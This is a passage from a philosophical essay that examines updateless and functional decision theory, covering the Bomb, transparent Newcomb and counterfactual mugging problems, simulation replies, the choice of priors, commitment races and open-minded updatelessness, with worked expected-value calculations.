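An updateless agent has no similar reason to change. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT just to pay, because an agent that would make this switch is an attractive target for blackmail. But they claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. If an updateless agent learns that someone will examine it tomorrow and fine it heavily for following UDT, it should rewrite itself today.

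A theory can recommend itself and still be wrong. A follower of alphabetical decision theory, who picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, would choose that theory over causal, evidential and functional decision theory. UDT recommends itself and CDT doesn't, but this is better evidence against CDT than for UDT, because it shows that followers of CDT can expect, by their own standard, to do better with a different procedure.

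Even this evidence applies only to predictions the agent can still influence. In Bomb, the predictor is long dead, and if she ran her simulation before the agent was born, CDT never recommends becoming someone who takes Left.

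## Whether the agent is certain, and whose outcomes count

Some defenders of UDT reply to Bomb that someone who sees a bomb in Left can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation. If they are right, she isn't certain of her situation, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't forbid her to take Left.

### What the simulation saw

This reply depends on what the predictor showed the simulation, as Wei Dai and the researcher Stuart Armstrong point out in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If the simulation saw an empty box, someone who sees a bomb knows that she is real, and even UDT recommends Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, she might be the simulation, and her choice would then determine what the real agent finds.

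Armstrong says the agent should take Left in this second version because the odds in the set-up make her almost certainly a simulation. But those odds depend on what she will choose. Suppose the predictor ran one simulation, which was certain to see a bomb, and the agent judges whether she is the simulation or the real agent by how likely each was to see one. If she is someone who takes Left, the real agent sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ cases, so she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is someone who takes Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so her chance of being the simulation is only about a half.

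This matters even under CDT, because a simulation's choice causes the predictor to plant the bomb or leave it out. Suppose the agent follows CDT and cares only about what happens to the real agent, even if she is the simulation. As before, losing D dollars would be as bad as burning to death.

| What she expects to do | Her chance of being the simulation | Expected cost of taking Left | Expected cost of taking Right |
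|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Almost 1 | About 2D × 10⁻²⁴ | About D |
| Take Right | About 1/2 | About D/2 | 100 dollars |

In the first row, she is almost certainly the simulation, so taking Right would put a bomb in the Left box and burn the real agent, whom she expects to take Left. In the second row, she has an even chance of being real, so taking Left would give her an even chance of burning. CDT therefore recommends whichever box she expects to take, as long as D is more than about 200 dollars.

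The possibility of being a simulation makes taking Left defensible, but it gives someone who was going to pay the 100 dollars no reason to change her mind. UDT does recommend Left, because it compares the two policies as wholes, but its defenders still have to justify that comparison.

The reply works better for the transparent Newcomb problem under the full-box rule. A conformist who sees the million has about a 50% chance of being the simulation. If she is, one-boxing raises the real agent's chance of finding a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth 979,020 dollars to that agent. If she isn't, one-boxing costs her 1,000 dollars. One-boxing is therefore better by about 491,000 dollars on average. Someone who expects to two-box has even more reason to one-box. Real two-boxers rarely see a full box, so if she sees one, she is 99% likely to be the simulation. A chance of about 0.1% would be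 enough to favor one-boxing. CDT then recommends leaving the 1,000 dollars, and the agent doesn't break Guaranteed Payoffs, because she isn't certain what her choice will bring.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this strategy for Newcomblike problems in general. They look for reasonable beliefs about where one is, or which copy one is, that would make CDT's recommendations match the policy that is best ex ante. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT allows with such beliefs include the best one. This does not rule out CDT allowing worse policies too, as it does in the Bomb calculation.

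### A simulation with nothing to lose

Those calculations assume that the simulation cares what happens to the real agent, but Dai points out that it might not. A selfish person could reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right if there is any chance that she is real. By the same reasoning, a selfish person who sees the million should take both boxes.

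Dai describes such a person as selfish "in an indexical way", meaning that what she wants depends on which individual she is. UDT can't represent these values because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, which include what happens to everyone but don't mark anyone as "me". Dai concludes that under UDT agents must in effect be altruistic towards their copies, since no copy can give its own fate extra weight for being its own. The utility function can still give copies different weights, as long as the weights don't depend on which copy is deciding. In Bomb, for example, it can count only the real agent's fate and not the simulation's, as in the calculation above.

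Dai thinks Right is the intuitively correct answer for an indexically selfish person, and that UDT can't produce it. He considers this a problem for a theory of human choice, because people plausibly have selfish values like these. He thinks it matters less for designing an AI, because giving them to an AI doesn't seem to make sense.

Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* blames the agent's selfishness instead. If identical copies value each other's interests to some extent, the simulated copy does better by choosing Left, so taking Right no longer has a guaranteed advantage. The commenter suggests that Bomb could at most show that combining FDT with copies that don't care about each other is incoherent.

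There is something unstable about indexical selfishness. Suppose you are about to become two copies, one of whom will choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other. You are equally likely to become either copy. Beforehand, you would want the chooser to give the other copy two scoops, since that gets you one scoop on average instead of half a scoop. Once you learn you are the chooser, you would rather have the single scoop yourself.

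This is why, as a commenter told Dai, even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before he opens his eyes. But if he has merely closed his eyes in front of the boxes, CDT gives him no selfish reason to commit. If he is real, the predictor has already made her forecast, and if he is the simulation, he won't be around to benefit.

The commenter suggested that a selfish person who hadn't bound himself adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who had failed to bind themselves and had seen a bomb. The commenter thought UDT would then recommend Right. Dai saw nothing wrong with this, but said that the person would no longer be selfish in the original sense, because he would care about whoever fitted a certain description. Dai said this might be an alien kind of selfishness, and the person might reasonably want to think for a long time before adopting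 it. In the meantime, UDT would not be compatible with his values.

### Predictors who run no simulation

An accurate predictor needn't simulate anyone, as Bomb* illustrates. One possible answer, suggested by a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. This may be true of a model that could predict everything the agent would say and do, but it is much less plausible when the predictor's model only needs to show whether the agent will take one box or two. She might learn that from a few facts about the agent's character, just as people can often tell what a friend will order.

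Cooper and colleagues also consider an approach they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, which doesn't model the world as running simulations. It could make CDT agree with the best policy for more predictors. But a defender of the approach would have to explain why someone who knows that nobody has simulated her, and who can see what is in the boxes, should be uncertain which copy she is.

If the agent doesn't know how the predictor works, the reply may still succeed in the transparent Newcomb problem, where a very small chance of being a simulation can justify one-boxing. But it fails in Bomb. Suppose burning to death would be as bad for the agent as losing ten billion dollars, and she expects to take Right. To justify changing to Left, she would have to put her chance of being real below about one in 100 million. She couldn't put it that low if there were any serious possibility that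 the predictor used a method other than simulation.

Armstrong accepts that the agent should take Right if the predictor didn't simulate her and she knows its forecast. He compares her to someone who wakes up in the middle of the Parfit's hitchhiker problem, after the driver has decided to rescue him. But UDT recommends Left even without a simulation, as long as the forecast depended on how she would react to the bomb. So the simulation reply can't justify UDT's advice in general.

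Critics can also stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows she is conscious, so she knows she is real. Defenders answer that the simulation would then differ from her in a way that could affect her choice, which would make it a poor guide to what she will do. That doesn't quite follow, because a program with no experiences could still produce the words "I am conscious, so I must be real" and choose Right, just as she would. The forecast would be accurate, and she would still be correct in thinking she wasn't the simulation.

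Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who favours one-boxing, also denies that the case for it can rest on uncertainty about being simulated. He makes the point about selfish simulations, and adds that a predictor might use genes or the behaviour of similar people instead of a simulation. He also imagines two perfect copies of a selfish computer program, each able to send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand for itself. He thinks it would be crazy to keep the thousand, since the other copy is bound to do the same. In his view, this remains true even if small differences let each copy know which one it is, as long as their choices are still closely correlated, so doubt about identity can't explain why each should send the million.

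Carlsmith finds a different thought experiment more persuasive, in which you practise Newcomb's problem with play money as often as you like. The big box is full every time you take it alone and empty every time you take both, however hard you try to trick the predictor. By the time real money is at stake, you would feel you knew what each choice led to, without ever wondering whether you were a simulation.

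His objections target the attempt to derive one-boxing from CDT, but they also apply to defenders of UDT who rely on the simulation in Bomb. The practice runs don't help these defenders either. Someone who practised Bomb with a harmless firework would learn that planning to take Left nearly always leads to an empty box, but also that on the rare occasions when there was a firework, taking Left set it off.

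### Identifying with the decision procedure

Some of UDT's supporters don't ask which copy the agent is. Vladimir Nesov, who introduced counterfactual mugging, suggests thinking of the agent as the algorithm that all its copies follow, because its choices can determine which copies exist. He imagines copies of an agent in rooms numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, all writing the same whole number on their blackboards. A room is occupied only if its number is within 1 of the number they write. If the algorithm's output is 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If it is 7, all the rooms are empty. Someone at a blackboard therefore can't assume she exists and then write whatever she likes, because her existence depends on what copies of her write.

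Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, takes a similar view and denies that its followers pass up guaranteed payoffs. Critics say the rescued hitchhiker could keep his 1,000 dollars and still be in the city. Soares replies that this outcome isn't possible if the driver forecasts accurately, because the hitchhiker would have died in the desert if his decision procedure had told him not to pay. By paying, he therefore chooses the better of the outcomes that are really possible. Soares accepts that critics may call this bad metaphysics, but he thinks that is a different objection from saying that the hitchhiker knowingly takes less.

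When the predictor is fallible, Soares divides the problem into a case where the predictor reasons accurately and one where she doesn't, and weights each by its probability. In Bomb, this method gives nearly all the weight to the accurate case, where taking Left means there was never a bomb. But the description of Bomb allows for mistakes, so someone who sees the bomb and takes Left doesn't contradict it. That person is in the one case in 10²⁴ where the predictor was wrong, and burns to death.

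Soares objects that similar reasoning about the hitchhiker treats the driver's accuracy as something the traveller can control. A critic can answer that the person in Bomb doesn't need to control the predictor's accuracy. She can see the bomb and knows what she is about to do, so she can infer that the predictor made a mistake.

It is also unclear why a person should identify with her decision procedure. Soares distinguishes between the two. A whole person has memories and tastes that a predictor may know nothing about, while the procedure that handles a simple choice is a small part of her and may also run elsewhere. He says that he can't personally control the past, but that his procedure controls what follows wherever it runs. This explains how one procedure could produce both the forecast and the choice. But the whole person burns, and she may care more about that than about how her procedure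 does elsewhere.

### Who benefits from the sure loss

If the agent does judge her choice by how well her decision procedure does overall, her loss may be justified by what other versions of her gain. On one description of Bomb, the person who burns saves 100 dollars for each of almost a trillion trillion other versions of herself. That would be worthwhile if they existed, but she is the last person in the universe, and the critics say she has no reason to believe in these other versions.

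Suppose there really were 10²⁴ people on distant planets who all follow the same procedure, each with their own predictor. If their policy is to take Left, about one of them will burn and the rest will each save 100 dollars. The unlucky one may care about the others very much, but their predictors have already made their forecasts, so her death won't cause any of them to save money. CDT therefore still recommends Right. EDT might recommend Left, because her choice is evidence about what the simulations of the others chose. In Bomb itself there are no others, so even a perfectly altruistic follower of EDT would take Right. To follow UDT in Bomb, she must give weight to people who would have existed only if things had gone differently.

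The same is true of counterfactual mugging, where the payment benefits only a version of the agent who saw the coin land the other way. The commenter who proposed the coin bet, writing in response to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Guaranteed Payoffs stops an agent from "cooperating with yourself across empirical branches". Critics can reply that cooperation needs two parties and one is missing here, because an agent that has seen the coin knows that nobody will receive the 10,000 dollars.

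Defenders could say that the agent cares about what would have happened in the other world, and that the prior measures how much. Giving up 100 dollars here for 10,000 there would then be a good trade. This answers the critics' claim that the weight on a world the agent has ruled out can only represent how likely it used to be. But it justifies paying only for agents with these unusual preferences, which someone who wants money in the actual world has no reason to share.

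Differing values can't fully explain the dispute in every case, even if UDT's followers care about all their possible versions and its critics care only about the one they turn out to be. In the prisoner's dilemma with a clone, FDT recommends staying silent even to someone who doesn't care how long the clone spends in prison. She stays silent because she expects the clone to do the same, which would shorten her own sentence. But a selfish person who has seen the bomb, and knows that she is real, can't expect any such benefit from taking Left.

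## From which earlier standpoint the policy is chosen

Someone who has seen the bomb and knows she is real gains nothing by taking Left. UDT's argument for taking it depends on beliefs she held, or might have held, before she looked. Every sure loss that UDT recommends likewise makes sense only from a standpoint where the facts were still uncertain. But people hold many different beliefs over their lives, and these favour different policies. Critics object that UDT doesn't settle which beliefs should count.

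### How far back to go

Joe Carlsmith raises this problem, although he doesn't think breaking Guaranteed Payoffs is a decisive reason to reject a theory. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the natural standpoint is just before the prediction. At that point the agent knows how the predictor works but not what the boxes will contain, and leaving the 1,000 dollars even when the million is visible looks like an excellent plan.

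Carlsmith asks why we should stop there. As a child, the agent may have belonged to a religion she now rejects, and she knew less than she does now. Few adults would want to carry out whatever plan seemed best to them at age seven. If we go back to before she was born, we have to imagine a soul about to enter some world and decide what it knows. It might not even know basic logic, in which case it would give some probability to worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

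The choice of standpoint can change the advice. From the desert, the hitchhiker's best plan is to pay the driver. Carlsmith suggests that from a much earlier standpoint, the best plan might be to refuse the lift, because this would discourage the hitchhiker's younger self from making foolish trips into the desert.

There may never have been a time when the agent knew the predictor's rule but not what was in the boxes, so going back just far enough to forget the contents may not work. Suppose a woman walks into a room, sees $1,000,000 in one open box and $1,000 in another, and then reads a notice explaining the predictor's rule. To reach UDT's usual advice, she has to take the rule into account but ignore the contents, even though she learned the contents first. If she ignores both, she is back to never having heard of the predictor, and if she ignores neither, she takes both boxes. Carlsmith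 says he doesn't know how we are supposed to pick out a standpoint that nobody has ever occupied.

### Two priors and one full box

The choice of prior can matter even when two agents agree about everything that could still happen to them. Suppose an agent might meet one of two strangers, or neither. The Rewarder offers her the transparent boxes and follows the full-box rule. The Punisher has no boxes, but fines people $1,000,000 if he predicts they would leave the $1,000 when they saw the Rewarder's full box. Both predict correctly 99% of the time.

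If she meets the Rewarder, a policy of leaving the 1,000 dollars is worth 979,010 dollars more than a policy of taking both boxes, as in the original problem. If she meets the Punisher, the policy of leaving the money brings a fine 99% of the time and the policy of taking both boxes only 1% of the time, so leaving the money costs her 980,000 dollars more on average.

| | Prior A | Prior B |
|---|---|---|
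| Chance of meeting the Rewarder | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of meeting the Punisher | 1% | 2% |
| Expected gain from leaving the $1,000, because of the Rewarder | $19,580 | $9,790 |
| Expected loss from leaving it, because of the Punisher | $9,800 | $19,600 |
| Best policy on seeing a full box | Leave the $1,000 | Take both boxes |

Once she has met the Rewarder, can see the million, and knows that the Punisher will never appear, UDT recommends a sure loss of 1,000 dollars if she started with prior A but not if she started with prior B. The two policies break even when the Rewarder is initially 980,000/979,010, or about 1.001, times as likely as the Punisher. This ratio rises with the size of the fine. For a billion-dollar fine, UDT recommends leaving the 1,000 dollars only if the Rewarder was initially at least about a thousand times as likely as the Punisher.

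Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes a similar case called Lizard World. An agent initially thinks it has a 50% chance of ending up on a planet of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. It ends up on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100. UDT recommends refusing if the lizards' reward is larger than the benefit of paying Omega, even though the agent now knows it will never meet the lizards.

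Demski thinks this is a general problem. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. UDT may never learn to ignore those worlds, in which case it will "obey random imperatives from imaginary Lizards".

Defenders can reply that ordinary Bayesian reasoning also starts from a prior that nobody has justified. This is true, but evidence usually makes the starting point matter less. Two people who began with priors A and B and updated on meeting the Rewarder would agree about everything relevant, and each would take both boxes. Under UDT, further evidence can't bring them to the same choice. A defender might add that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is its best description of the world. Demski answers that Alice can consider Bob's beliefs, or her own future beliefs, more accurate than her current ones,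 as long as she doesn't yet know those other beliefs in detail.

Another reply is that a stated puzzle comes with its own prior, as Demski had argued in response to MacAskill. This works well if the puzzle describes how the agent came to face its choice. But Demski now emphasises how much the reader has to fill in. In counterfactual mugging, the reader is told that the coin has already landed, and supplies the earlier standpoint from which each side had a 50% chance. Real agents, such as the woman who reads the notice too late, also have to learn which puzzle they are facing, and they can't ask an author which of their observations to ignore.

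### What the principle ruled out

Guaranteed Payoffs would prevent a bad prior from justifying the most pointless sacrifices. Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a one in a million chance that a certain spirit exists. The spirit would give ten billion dollars to anyone it predicts would burn 1,000 dollars on learning for certain that it doesn't exist. If its predictions are 99% accurate, a policy of burning the money raises the agent's expected reward by 0.000001 × 0.98 × 10,000,000,000 = 9,800 dollars and costs at most 1,000 dollars.

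The agent then learns for certain that there is no spirit. An ordinary updater would keep the money, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires, but UDT recommends burning it.

Carlsmith's example is a policy of carving statues in the desert and burning yourself as an offering to "the average of all logically impossible Gods". He worries that once we allow people to destroy something valuable for certain, we lose a basic way of ruling out absurd policies and rely on calculations that nobody knows how to do.

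Defenders of UDT can say that one in a million is far too high a prior probability for the spirit. At one in a billion, the expected reward would be only 9.80 dollars, and UDT would recommend keeping the money. But with a large enough reward, UDT would again recommend giving the money up, so its defenders need an account of which priors are reasonable, and the rule for choosing policies doesn't supply one.

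Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't exclude every foolish sacrifice either. Someone who updates but still thinks the spirit might exist could burn money to please it. The principle only forbids sacrifices for possibilities she has ruled out. UDT adds exactly these sacrifices, so someone who gives up the principle needs another way to tell the sensible ones from the absurd ones.

### Facts the agent could work out

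The problem is harder if the agent must ignore a mathematical fact, as in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose the digit is odd, so Omega asks for the 100 dollars.

Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so on a standard prior the digit was certain to be odd and the policy of paying was always worth −100 dollars. The agent can value the policy at 4,950 dollars only if its prior makes odd and even equally likely. But the prior must also include enough arithmetic to calculate the 4,950. So it must leave some mathematical facts uncertain but not others, and we need a reason for choosing which ones.

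An agent with a fast enough computer could calculate the digit before Omega arrived, and UDT would still recommend paying if its prior treated the digit as unknown. This seems less reasonable when the digit is familiar. The first decimal digit of pi is 1, and few people would give Omega 100 dollars because that digit might have been even, even though everyone was once too young to know it.

It is also unclear what would have happened if the digit had been even. Unlike a coin that landed heads, an odd digit of pi could not have turned out differently, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. FDT already faces this difficulty because it requires supposing that the agent's decision function had returned something else. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main open question for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible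 Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on graphical models and another based on searching for proofs.

A simpler proposal is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent would then pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse after working out a digit of pi. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) suggests this rule because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepts that such an agent would lose money if Omega often used digits of pi, but doubts that this would be common.

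Soto replies that philosophers have long questioned whether there is a sharp line between facts learned by reasoning and facts learned by looking. He also worries that other agents might refuse to follow the same rule and exploit those who do. The transparent boxes illustrate the first difficulty. If the predictor's program is simple enough, the agent might be able to run it and calculate that the big box is full. Under the proposed rule, she should then treat the million as settled and take both boxes, but she should leave the $1,000 if she learns the same fact by looking.

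### Committing too early

An agent that binds itself to an early standpoint may do so before it understands its situation. Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both drivers do this at once, they crash. Agents that care only about consequences have a reason to commit before their rivals do, and therefore with little time to think.

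Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a set of commitments all at once. His main concern is AI systems, which might be able to bind themselves by rewriting their own code. But he also reports that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that these races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two people are dividing ten dollars, and one commits to demanding six when five would be fair. Yudkowsky would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6, so it would earn slightly less than five dollars on average. Wei Dai was less confident, because he didn't know how to turn this answer into a general decision theory. In 2011 he had proposed UDT2, a revision of his own theory, but he says in *"UDT2" and "against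 UD+ASSA"* that he isn't very happy with it.

Soto thinks the difficulty has no neat solution. A driver who waits to see whether her rival has committed can avoid a crash, but a rival who foresees this will commit and win. Letting her choice depend on what she learns protects her from some mistakes but also exposes her to exploitation.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn something and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the earlier self must then decide which later choices should depend on which information. In his view, no rule can settle this independently of the agent's beliefs. For example, if two updateless drivers each start out confident that the other will swerve, both will drive straight.

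### Priors that can change

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose letting agents revise their priors when they think of new possibilities. Their example is also a game of Chicken. A predictor forecasts Alice's policy, then moves before she does. Alice loses nothing if he swerves, 1 unit if he drives straight and she swerves, and 10 units if they crash. A normal predictor swerves if he expects her to drive straight whatever he does, so always driving straight seems to be her best policy.

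The predictor then drives straight at Alice, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be reckless, meaning that he never swerves for anyone. If she sticks to her original policy, she will lose 10 units when she could lose only 1 by swerving. Macé and his co-authors recommend asking what prior she should have had if she had thought of reckless predictors from the start. If the probability of a reckless predictor on that prior is p, always driving straight loses 10p units on average, while swerving whenever the predictor drives straight loses 1. She should therefore swerve now if p is above 1/10.

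This is an improvement, but it doesn't restore Guaranteed Payoffs. If p is 5%, Alice should still crash, because her policy loses only half a unit on average. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent who understood the set-up beforehand learns of no new possibility when she sees the million, so she still leaves the 1,000 dollars.

Open-mindedness can also make an agent exploitable. If thinking of reckless predictors would revise Alice's prior so that she swerves, a normal predictor can drive straight just to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best on the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy on the revised prior, but do not settle how agents should choose priors or handle mathematical uncertainty.

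In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski also considers eventually updating on ordinary facts. Suppose Omega comes back every week to ask for another 100 dollars, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given 10,000 dollars every week to agents who would pay. Under UDT, the agent keeps paying forever, because each payment is as good on the prior as the first. After 100 weeks the agent has given up 10,000 dollars, and many people who would have paid once will feel they are wasting their money.

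Under the rule Demski considers, the agent accepts each fact after a delay, so it pays for a while and then stops. The rule doesn't specify how long the delay should be, and Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires it. Before the toss, the agent would also have wanted to stop itself from changing its mind later. Demski replies that this matters only if the agent should trust its original prior. He imagines people who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and want to build an AI that follows it. One candidate would lead to disaster, so they would want the AI to find out which one was theirs.

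His *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes balancing the possibilities by dividing the prior into hypotheses and treating them like parties to a negotiation. If no agreement would benefit them all, the agent acts like an ordinary updater. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get from ordinary updating.

Suppose "I will meet the Rewarder" and "I will meet the Punisher" are the only hypotheses, and this is the agent's only decision. The fallback is to take both boxes. Leaving the 1,000 dollars would be worth 979,010 dollars more than the fallback under the first hypothesis and 980,000 less under the second, so there is no agreement and she takes both boxes. Her choice therefore no longer depends on whether the Rewarder was initially more likely. But a very unlikely hypothesis could block an otherwise good policy in the same way, unless a wider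 bargain made up for the loss under that hypothesis.

The result also depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. In counterfactual mugging, if "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis, paying has an expected value of 4,950 dollars under it, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses 100 dollars under heads with nothing in return, so the agent refuses. Instead of deciding which standpoint to use, we now have to decide which uncertainties to group into one hypothesis.

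Soto calls the range of intermediate theories a "lattice", since two theories may each ignore facts that the other takes into account. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which agents using any of several versions of UDT would keep their properties over time. This bears on whether an updateless agent would want to stay updateless, which defenders had often assumed without proof. In May 2026, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page Demski edits, still described the approach as one that "seeks to combine" the advantages of updating and not updating.

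### Starting from present beliefs

A defender of updateless decision theory can avoid appealing to childhood beliefs or unborn souls by starting from what she believes now. She resolves to follow, from today on, whatever policy looks best given her present beliefs. These include everything she has learned so far, so she needn't imagine a standpoint she has never occupied.

Whether the agent must still accept a sure loss in the transparent Newcomb problem depends on when she starts. Suppose the predictor uses the full-box rule and she later finds, or has already found, that the big box is full.

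| When she starts | What she believes about the big box | What she should do when it is full |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | It is not yet full or empty | Leave the $1,000 |
| After the prediction, before looking | It is already full or empty, but she doesn't know which | Leave the $1,000 |
| After looking | It is full | Take both boxes |

If she chooses her policy after the prediction but before looking, she can't cause the box to be full. But her policy still bears on what the predictor probably forecast. Under UDT, leaving the 1,000 dollars is therefore still the better policy, and she should accept that sure loss when she sees the million.

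If she starts using UDT while looking at the million, her present beliefs rule out an empty box. She therefore scores every policy only in worlds where the box is full. Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 dollars in those worlds, so UDT and Guaranteed Payoffs give the same answer.

Choosing a policy from the present standpoint therefore avoids a sure loss only when the agent already knows the relevant facts. She may still have to accept a sure loss the next time she looks into a box. It also means that the woman who read the notice too late should take both boxes. Defenders who think she should leave the 1,000 dollars have to appeal to a standpoint from before she looked, but she didn't know the predictor's rule then.

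A defender must also explain why she should start today and never start again. If she started again every morning, her policy would take into account everything she had learned the day before. If she did so at every moment, she would be an ordinary updater and would never break Guaranteed Payoffs. To be updateless, she must keep using the beliefs she held on some particular date. Suppose an agent sees the million on Tuesday. If she started on Monday, after the prediction, she should leave the 1,000 dollars, but if she doesn't start until Wednesday, she should take both boxes.
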